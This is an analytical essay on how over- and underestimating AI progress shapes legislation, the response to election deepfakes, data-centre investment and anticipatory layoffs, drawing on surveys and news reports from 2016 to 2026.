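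California has since moved towards process regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the evidence dilemma to argue for transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. A few months later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The new law came only a year after the veto, so in this case insisting on evidence changed the kind of law more than it delayed it.

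### "Much too early" in 2016

Ten years ago, some well-informed people thought that governments could safely leave AI alone for a while. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) quotes Andrew McAfee, a co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, who wrote that it was "way too early for explicit AI policy", and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". Both remarks imply that governments would still have enough time if they started later.

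A law proposed in spring 2016 that needed 88 months, like the AI Act, would have taken full effect in summer 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On that schedule, 2016 was hardly too early to start. But legislators would probably have written the law for driverless cars, drones and autonomous weapons, since people were discussing those examples at the time, and would then have had to rewrite it for language models.

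McAfee and Hassabis were therefore probably right about detailed rules, but Hassabis was wrong that it was too early even to think about them. Brundage and Bryson wanted governments to build expertise and plan ahead, which would have been useful whichever kind of AI succeeded. They also warned that schools were planning for the next 15 to 20 years as if AI would change nothing, and children who started school that year are now about 16.

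### What officials expect, and who advises them

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it. Overall, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Yet nearly half expected AI to reduce jobs in their community between 2025 and 2050, while 17% expected it to increase them.

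Between the two surveys, the share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. This fits the idea that officials who see AI advance become more willing to act. However, Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences. ChatGPT showed what AI could do, but it also brought a lot of news coverage and public concern, which may also have influenced officials.

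The surveys from 2026 mostly cover people who work around legislators. Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026) reports the views of 301 American and European lawmakers, staffers, advocates and analysts. In that survey, 92% of the Americans and 70% of the Europeans supported stronger regulation, and more than half of the Americans believed that AI was already hurting the labour market. Hartley and colleagues, however, found no significant rise in layoffs through 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI, so some policy specialists may be overestimating AI's present effects.

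*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, Axios, 2026) quotes critics who doubt that politicians who don't use AI can grasp how rapidly it is changing. But aides do much of the drafting, and *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (HillFaith, 2026) reports that more than half of congressional aides use AI at work at least sometimes. In Britain, Rusbridger (*Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*) asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 members of Parliament had the expertise to question AI companies and got one name, which is very weak evidence. He is more convincing on the 2008 financial crisis, when almost everyone who understood the derivatives involved worked for the firms that traded them.

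None of these surveys reports when officials expect AI to reach a particular capability, so it is unclear whether officials underestimate the pace of progress as much as the public does.

Governments also lack staff to carry out the rules they pass. Many US states have appointed officials to lead their work on AI without giving them enough staff, money or authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), which describes a survey by the association of state chief information officers. Governments can start hiring before they know which risks will materialise, so they could shorten this part of the lead time now.

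### Ignorance or obstruction?

Comparing Congress with state legislatures helps to separate underestimation from other causes of delay. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. State legislators have no obvious advantage in understanding AI, yet states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026 (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most powerful models, and Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits (Transparency Coalition, *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety*, 2026).

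In the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Americans favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, including 79% of Republicans. A lack of public support therefore does not explain the delay. But that support puts little pressure on Congress, because few voters rank AI as their top issue.

Much of the federal debate has been about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states and steered others towards child safety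 and data centres, which the order left to them. But ten of the 21 legislatures that had not enacted AI laws were still in session, and he found no clear link between a state's inaction and the broadband money it could lose.

Lobbying has a mixed record. A technology trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia also opposes a proposal in Congress to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

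The bills awaiting the new Congress show that at least some of its members take rapid progress seriously. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists one bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and another that would ban the release of superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act's co-author Lori Trahan is adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

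These sponsors are hardly typical, though. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in November, and a new caucus on AI safety includes a little over two dozen of the House's 435 members. Other members may oppose the bills because they think AI is improving slowly, or for unrelated reasons.

Even if every member of Congress expected rapid AI progress, an AI law would face the same obstacles. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts investigations and budget fights more than new AI laws. Lau and colleagues also report that some of the majority's incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own powers.

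Rivalry with China means that correcting an underestimate of AI progress can also make a legislature slower to regulate. Bengio and colleagues note that governments may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same. That fear grows as people expect AI to be more powerful. A senator who learns that AI is improving faster than she thought might support stricter testing, or she might oppose anything that could help China catch up.

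Congress has moved quickly on data centres. Senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, with support from both parties. The case for the bill rests on electricity bills, not on forecasts of AI progress.

Ignorance more plausibly explains why legislatures haven't yet drafted some laws. The recent state laws that Transparency Coalition describes mostly address harms people can already see, such as chatbots that endanger children. Preparation for large job losses is much less advanced, although 76% of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey thought retraining would be beneficial. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, which is a short time to learn a new occupation. Congress can extend benefits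 quickly in an emergency, as it did in spring 2020, because a system for paying them already exists. It can't add thousands of training places and instructors that fast.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund for retraining and tuition. He and Republican Senator Mike Rounds also introduced a bill to create a commission that would identify ways Congress could support workers as AI changes the job market. After the commission reported, Congress would still have to draft, pass and fund any measures the commission recommended.

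## How overestimation leads to panic, premature rules and misdirected money

Creating a commission to study AI and jobs commits Congress to very little. That caution is wise if overestimating AI leads to panic, premature rules and wasted money, but each of these harms needs its own evidence. Alarm in a poll amounts to panic only if it leads people to act in ways that leave them worse off. An early law may still be a good one, and an expensive data centre may still pay for itself.

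### The flood of fakes expected in 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many prominent people expected AI to distort the results. They especially feared deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. The journalist Maria Ressa had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would be used to spread misleading information.

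In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed every case that WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78, nobody had meant to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a News Literacy Project count that found seven times as many fakes made by ordinary editing as AI-generated ones in the US campaign.

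The best-known deceptive case was a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. If production costs had been limiting disinformation, a drop from a few hundred dollars to $1 would have led to much more of it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the harder problem is getting people to see a fake, which AI doesn't make any easier.

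A fake also has to persuade the people who see it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads made very little difference. These studies tested ordinary campaigning. Conversations with chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments, but the researchers paid participants to take part, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to a chatbot.

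Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis supports their own earlier prediction that AI would cause no "misinformation apocalypse", and it leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. But a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries, and the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results. All these researchers could have missed a small effect in a close race, but they are unlikely to have missed the flood of misinformation that people had expected.

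The forecasters were largely right about AI's capability, since it could already make convincing fakes cheaply, but they overestimated how much those fakes would affect voters. Better information about how rarely people change their vote might have corrected that mistake, while better information about AI would not have.

### What the alarm made people do

*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested how warnings about disinformation affect readers. In May 2022, 596 Americans read an alarming article about disinformation in general, and 590 read a balanced version that added evidence that disinformation reaches few people. A control group of 604 read neither. On seven-point scales, the alarming article raised support for restricting online speech and lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points each. Both effects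 were small and barely statistically significant, and readers were as willing as the control group to accept election results. The alarming article may have had little effect because people were already worried about disinformation. The control group rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7, while readers of the balanced article rated it 0.81 points lower.

People angry about fakes may also blame AI when they should blame the politicians who use it to deceive. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. Learning that parties had used AI to deceive voters increased support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development, but did not significantly reduce the parties' favourability. Banning all AI development would sacrifice a great deal to stop fake campaign videos. Meanwhile, politicians who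 lose no support over these videos have little reason to stop using them.

These studies measured opinions but did not check whether people skipped voting or stopped following the news. The clearest changes in behaviour came from companies and legislators. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 campaign. By the 2026 midterms, about 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

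Some of these precautions may have helped. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and others who use AI in political content tend to make its use obvious, or use it for promotion, to limit legal and reputational risks. The prospect of punishment may be one reason there were so few deceptive fakes. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that the alarm draws attention away from greater dangers, such as purges of voter rolls and attacks on the press. But they concede that overreacting to AI's risks may, on average, do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

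### The midterms of 2026

Spending on AI-generated campaign ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million two years later, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, whose figures appear in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans. One ad for Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, showed his opponent and other left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Rogers lost, as did many other candidates supported by AI-generated ads.

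Strategists told KPBS that the ads hadn't moved voters, partly because many were absurd. The losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, because voters generally swung against Republicans and Rogers might have done worse without the ad. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see it. Foreign campaigns also seem to have had little effect. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

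Some alarm about AI in 2026 rested on documented incidents, so it wasn't overestimation. In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, which real news outlets published. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), by a Brennan Center for Justice researcher, describes the center's tests of chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Voters therefore have good reason to worry that they can't tell real videos from fake ones, and companies have good reason to tighten their security after this year's AI-enabled hacks. But concluding that fakes decided the midterms goes well beyond the evidence.

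Election results also can't show whether fakes are eroding trust. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that deepfakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Exaggerated warnings can erode trust too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite several studies in which people who had read warnings about disinformation became less likely to believe news, whether true or false.

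### When a rule is premature

A rule is premature if it targets the wrong thing, blocks a better rule later, or imposes early costs that legislators could have avoided by waiting, without losing the rule's benefit. Early costs alone do not make a rule premature, because most rules cost something before they help anyone. A company, for example, has to pay for a safety audit before the audit can find a fault.

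Some deepfake laws cover only fakes made with AI. If fakes made by ordinary editing outnumber AI-generated ones by seven to one, these laws miss seven out of eight. They can also restrict legitimate speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. The judge found that the law probably violated the right to free speech. In August 2025 he struck down a related law that required large platforms to remove such material, because federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A narrower rule against impersonating candidates to mislead people about voting would avoid many of these problems. The United States already had rules against deceptive robocalls, and the consultant behind the fake Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony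 charges.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025. On 14 May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Polis signed a narrower one to replace it.

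The table compares the two laws, using Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes an important decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision |
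| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Required | Not required |
| Detailed rules from officials | Optional | Mandatory |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, but never took effect | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it |

The 2024 Act doesn't clearly fail the first test. It aimed to prevent discrimination, and a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate as easily as an advanced one, so legislators didn't need to overestimate AI to support the Act. If Maria, the payroll clerk, applied for a new job, an unfair screening tool would harm her even if it was bad at writing spreadsheet formulas.

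The Colorado Act does worse on the second test. Companies had two years to prepare for duties that never applied, and whatever they spent on duties that the new law left out did little for the public. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says that many in the technology industry feared the Act would lead companies to avoid Colorado. Those companies had an interest in saying so, and nobody could test their claim because the Act never took effect.

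Colorado's 2024 AI Act didn't block a later rule either, because the legislature replaced it. People who defend early rules often say that legislators can amend them. Colorado shows that they can, but that the process is slow and the amendment may not reflect anything learned from the original. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. A bipartisan committee recommended the new version without any record of how the old one worked. If the 2024 Act had applied to a few large employers for even a year, the committee could have compared its costs with the discrimination it prevented.

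### Bans on new data centres

Some of the local measures that voters approved in November were moratoria, or temporary bans, on data centres. A moratorium can protect a town's water supply or keep down noise, but it probably won't slow AI down, because companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute cites a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia as an example of investment going abroad, though it offers no evidence that local opposition in the United States caused the expansion.

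A town that imposes a moratorium on data centres immediately gives up tax revenue and construction jobs and avoids the extra demand for power and water. A moratorium with an end date can also give officials time to write a better rule, for example on who pays for new power lines. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban, which would be much harder to justify as protection for local water or electricity supplies, because some places have plenty of both. The Cato Institute opposes a national ban but thinks communities should decide for themselves, even when they refuse a data centre. Many opponents of data centres see little use for more AI, so these measures are not good evidence that overestimation leads to premature rules.

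### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor also made the best-known general case against drastic early rules in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that they weren't calling AI unimportant. They rejected both utopian and dystopian forecasts, which they think tend to treat AI like a separate species.

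Their argument depends on separating invention from use. In Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the first stage is a new method, such as a language model. Developers then build products with it, such as a code editor. People adopt the products and eventually reorganise their work around them. Faster progress in the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the last. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. If AI spreads the same way, Maria's employer will need years to change its payroll systems, even if a model that could do her job already exists. Governments would then have time to see problems as they emerge.

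Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limiting the damage when something goes wrong, which they call resilience, over drastic attempts to prevent dangerous AI from existing. Stronger cybersecurity, for example, helps against attackers whatever tools they use. In a summary reposted from AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic interventions designed for superintelligent AI would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. To keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, a government might license a few developers and forbid others from publishing theirs. Those few companies would face less competition and have more influence over the officials who supervise them. A flaw in one of their models would also affect more people, because there would be fewer alternatives.

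Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In a later guide to the essay, they called this reaction strange, because a single product release is little evidence about the course of AI. Models that can finish a week-long task don't refute their thesis either, since it mainly concerns how quickly people put such models to use. The layoff data so far, which end in 2025, also fit slow diffusion.

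Critics doubt that AI will spread so slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits sharing that wish. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Meikle studied, but it doesn't make the thesis false. A stronger objection is that AI could speed up the later stages as well. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent may be able to help rewrite a company's software. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* argues that autonomous agents and automated research could bring transformative effects within years instead of decades.

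Slow diffusion also protects some people better than others. It gives Maria time, because her employer has to reorganise before it can replace her. It does much less to protect a hospital from hackers, because a single group with a capable model is enough to attack it. Resilience is the right response to that danger, but hospitals need years to replace old software and train staff, so even someone who fully accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has reason to start now. Their argument is most persuasive against measures that are hard to reverse, such as limiting AI development to a few companies, and it gives legislatures little reason to wait.

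### Money spent ahead of returns

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. Much of it pays for data centres and their chips. Revenue from AI is much smaller but growing quickly. The Centre for Future Generations cites a projection of $3.7 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2024. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second extends current sales over a whole year.

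Companies can recover the cost of a data centre over the years they use it. Suppose they spend half of the $725 billion on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last 20. They then have to earn about $91 billion a year to replace what wears out, before paying for electricity or staff. If they spend as much every year for five years, they will have to earn about $450 billion a year. AI could bring in that much if revenue keeps growing as it has, but not if growth soon slows. So we can't tell from the 2026 figures whether investors have overestimated AI.

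Estimates for individual products can also be misleading. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 models brought in about $3.4 billion and cost roughly $100 million to train, but acknowledges that this leaves out the cost of running the models for customers. OpenAI as a whole was spending more than it earned and, according to some forecasts, would continue to do so until 2029.

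The centre sees signs of a bubble in inflated valuations and in companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but thinks AI differs from earlier bubbles because it has proven capabilities and substantial revenue. That isn't much reassurance, because investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works if they overestimate how fast demand will grow. Britain's railways had paying passengers during the investment mania of the 1840s, and American telecoms companies had millions of customers in the 1990s.

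The telecoms boom is a good example because it involved a doubling time. In the late 1990s, WorldCom and others claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report. Traffic had briefly grown about that fast in the middle of the decade, but the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that by the late 1990s it was doubling only about once a year. A company that used the 100-day figure to plan three years ahead would have expected traffic to grow nearly 2,000-fold, when it actually grew about eightfold. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and both Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

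Much of the fibre stayed in the ground, however, and later helped carry video and other services cheaply. Shareholders and lenders had paid for a network that other people used. Railway investors left behind tracks that trains ran on for generations. If AI investment collapsed, the buildings and power connections would remain useful. But the chips would not last nearly as long as fibre or tracks, so the public would probably be left with less for each dollar lost.

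### Who pays if investors are wrong

Taxpayers who never bought shares in an AI company can still lose money, because many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. This leaves less for schools or means higher taxes for others. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the legislature's audit commission. An exemption may be worthwhile if it attracts jobs and investment that would otherwise go elsewhere, but the state loses money if the company would have built there anyway or closes the data centre after a few years.

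Electricity customers bear a similar risk. Utilities plan power plants and lines years in advance, so one could build a plant for data centres that never open. Regulators may then let it recover the cost from its other customers over decades. Pension savers are exposed too, because the four companies are among the largest holdings in funds that track the US stock market. Suppose they make up a sixth of Maria's retirement fund. If their shares fell by half and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about 8% of its value.

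Company executives, investors, utility planners and the officials who grant tax breaks make the decisions that would lead to these losses, so the general public's overestimation would not cause them. Some of these decision-makers may not expect the investment to pay off, but fear losing customers to a competitor that builds more. Telling voters that AI is less capable than they think would therefore do little to prevent waste. Contracts that make data-centre owners pay for the power capacity they request, even if they never use it, would protect Maria whether or not the investors are right.

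## Layoffs, hiring freezes and study choices based on expected AI capability

An anticipatory cut is a layoff or hiring freeze that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work, before AI actually does it. If Maria's employer overestimates AI, it may dismiss her before any software can run the payroll, so its mistake can harm her more than an investor's would. Students make a similar bet when they avoid a subject because they expect AI to take the jobs it leads to.

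### Three explanations for the same layoff

Suppose a company lays off four of its ten payroll clerks and tells the press that AI has made them unnecessary. If an AI system has been producing the company's payslips for months, the company cut jobs after AI took over the work. If managers have only just ordered the system, the cut is anticipatory. If the company lost a big customer and would have dismissed the clerks anyway, blaming AI is "AI washing", a term that Tom's Hardware credits to Sam Altman. Executives have a motive to do this because replacing staff with AI sounds better to investors than losing customers.

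Outsiders could usually tell which explanation was true if they had the company's records. Usage logs would show whether AI was doing the clerks' work before they left. If the remaining clerks worked overtime to process the payslips after the layoffs, or the company brought in contractors to do it, managers had cut too early. If there were fewer payslips to process, lost business was the more likely cause. Later rehiring suggests that the company cut too much, but it could also mean that business recovered.

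Layoffs attributed to AI often have several causes. The payments company Block cut about 40% of its workforce, or more than 4,000 people, in early 2026 because of AI, according to Fortune (2026). But Block's workforce had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, so it may also have been correcting earlier overhiring. Other companies lay people off to pay for AI, so those layoffs result from AI's cost rather than its capabilities.

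US employers attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the total, according to figures from the research firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Fortune. Because the count relies on employers' own explanations, it includes AI washing. It leaves out layoffs where the employer didn't mention AI, and jobs that were never advertised. New York State began asking on its mass-layoff notices in March 2025 whether automation was a cause, but none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices by early 2026 had said yes. That suggests some AI washing, since a false statement to the state is riskier than a vague one to investors. But an employer that cut jobs in anticipation of AI could also honestly answer no, because no technology had replaced anyone yet.

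### How many employers cut early

The best-known evidence of anticipatory cuts comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan conducted the survey and described it in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired* (Custers) summarises the result: 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% reported large layoffs tied to AI they had implemented. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the full report as saying that anticipatory cuts were "thirty times" as numerous.

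That ratio is misleading because the 60% includes cuts of any size and the 2% only large ones. In the survey, 21% of executives reported large anticipatory cuts and 39% smaller ones, so comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one. The report recommends training, and HRTech Cube's *Study: Firms Cut Jobs for Expected AI Gains, Not Actual Value* identifies the researchers' institute as the research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells training to companies.

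Results from other surveys vary widely. *'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) cites a Gartner survey that found even more cuts, but McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* found far fewer. *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (Axios, 2026) reports a KPMG survey in which most chief executives expected AI to increase hiring. AI News (2026) describes the largest study, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by teams that included researchers at three central banks.

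| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, cited by Zepeda | 350 executives at billion-dollar companies already using AI agents and other automation | 80% had cut staff |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 senior executives | 60% had cut staff in anticipation of AI |
| McKinsey | Participants in its 2026 global survey | 14% reported AI-related cuts in the past year |
| KPMG, reported by Axios | US chief executives | 9% planned AI-related cuts in 2026, 55% expected more hiring |
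| Central-bank teams, reported by AI News | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Over 90% saw no change in headcount from AI in three years |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different people. Gartner surveyed only large companies that were already automating, and Zepeda doesn't say how many of their cuts were due to AI. The wording of the questions also matters, because an executive who laid people off in anticipation of AI could truthfully say that AI itself hadn't yet changed the headcount. But that can hardly explain the whole difference between 60% and less than 10%. The central-bank study is better evidence of how common AI-related cuts are, because it is much larger and its researchers had nothing to sell. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is more useful for the order of events, since it indicates that companies that cut jobs because of AI often do so before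 AI takes over the work.

Executives have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their headcount. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected cuts within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents reported any. Yet 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the following year. The two surveys may have reached different people, so comparing them is only a rough test of the forecasts. The executives may have been right about AI's capability but wrong about how quickly companies would put it to use. KPMG's chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Axios that "it takes time to revise process" and that most companies can't yet see a return on their AI.

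Surveys differ on whether executives expect larger cuts. S&P Global put AI's net effect on employment at −5 points over the past year but forecast −2 points for 2026.

### Why a freeze makes more sense than an early layoff

A company can lose money by laying off a worker before AI can do her job, even if its forecast of AI progress is right. Suppose it pays Maria $5,000 a month for work worth $6,000, and AI will be able to do that work in 12 months. If her severance pay would be the same either way, dismissing her now rather than in a year costs the company $12,000. An early layoff makes sense only if her colleagues can absorb her work, the company urgently needs the cash, or her work is worth less than she is paid, and none of these reasons depends on AI.

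A forecast is a better reason not to hire someone new. Let v be the monthly value of the work, w the monthly cost of the worker, and m the number of months before AI takes over. Let k be the cost of recruiting, training and eventually dismissing the worker. Hiring pays only if

(v − w) × m > k

With the same $1,000 monthly margin and a k of $18,000, the job has to last more than 18 months for the employer to make a profit. An employer who expects AI to take over the job in 12 months won't hire. If AI takes 36 months, the employer has given up $18,000 and an applicant has missed three years of work.

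Companies in the Gartner survey that cut the most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut the least, so deeper cuts don't seem to have raised returns. The cuts may still have helped, though, if companies in trouble cut more and would have done worse otherwise.

In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Mark Ma (2026), a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that AI layoffs make AI less useful. He and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years, comparing them with the companies' financial results and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts rose together, and some companies began laying people off before investing, to free up money for AI. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the layoffs,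 although Block's jumped.

Ma's team also analysed what managers said about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls. The managers were consistently optimistic. Their optimism had no significant relationship to productivity, but employees' opinion of AI did. Employees were much more negative about AI than they were in their reviews generally, mostly because they feared for their jobs, and their opinion of it fell sharply when companies announced AI layoffs.

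Ma concludes that layoffs create insecurity, which makes employees resist AI and reduces its benefits. The fall in employees' opinion after an announcement supports the first part of this argument. The link to productivity is only a correlation, and the causation could be reversed if employees of productive, well-run companies are happier with the AI they are given. The 90% in the title comes from a study by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, not from Ma's own data. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, based on a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that AI had raised labour productivity, especially in finance and high-skill services. Both findings could be right if a minority of companies made most of the gains.

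### What Anthropic heard from its customers

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Anthropic was studying its own clients, and it left out companies that had stopped using Claude, as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out. The economists chose a varied sample, from law firms and hedge funds to a trucking company, but don't claim it is representative.

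Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two of the companies studied said AI had eliminated a position and cost someone their job. Five had pushed out staff who refused to use AI. About two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, while ten had hired more because of it, mostly to introduce the technology and provide IT support. TechRadar reports that only 11% had reduced hiring, but that figure may be a share of the nearly 300 uses of AI the economists catalogued, not of the companies.

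*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that most of the companies that hired less were growing without adding staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Once one company had an AI agent checking documents, it dropped more than nine in ten of its planned reviewer hires. This cut wasn't anticipatory, because the agent was already working. An anticipatory cut would be turning down applicants because the company expects next year's agent to be better, but employment statistics don't distinguish between the two.

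Companies often cut contractors first. Nine companies had cut outsourced work, and one financial company had let go well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A company that can describe a task clearly enough to send it abroad can often give the same description to an AI system. American layoff figures would leave out most of these people.

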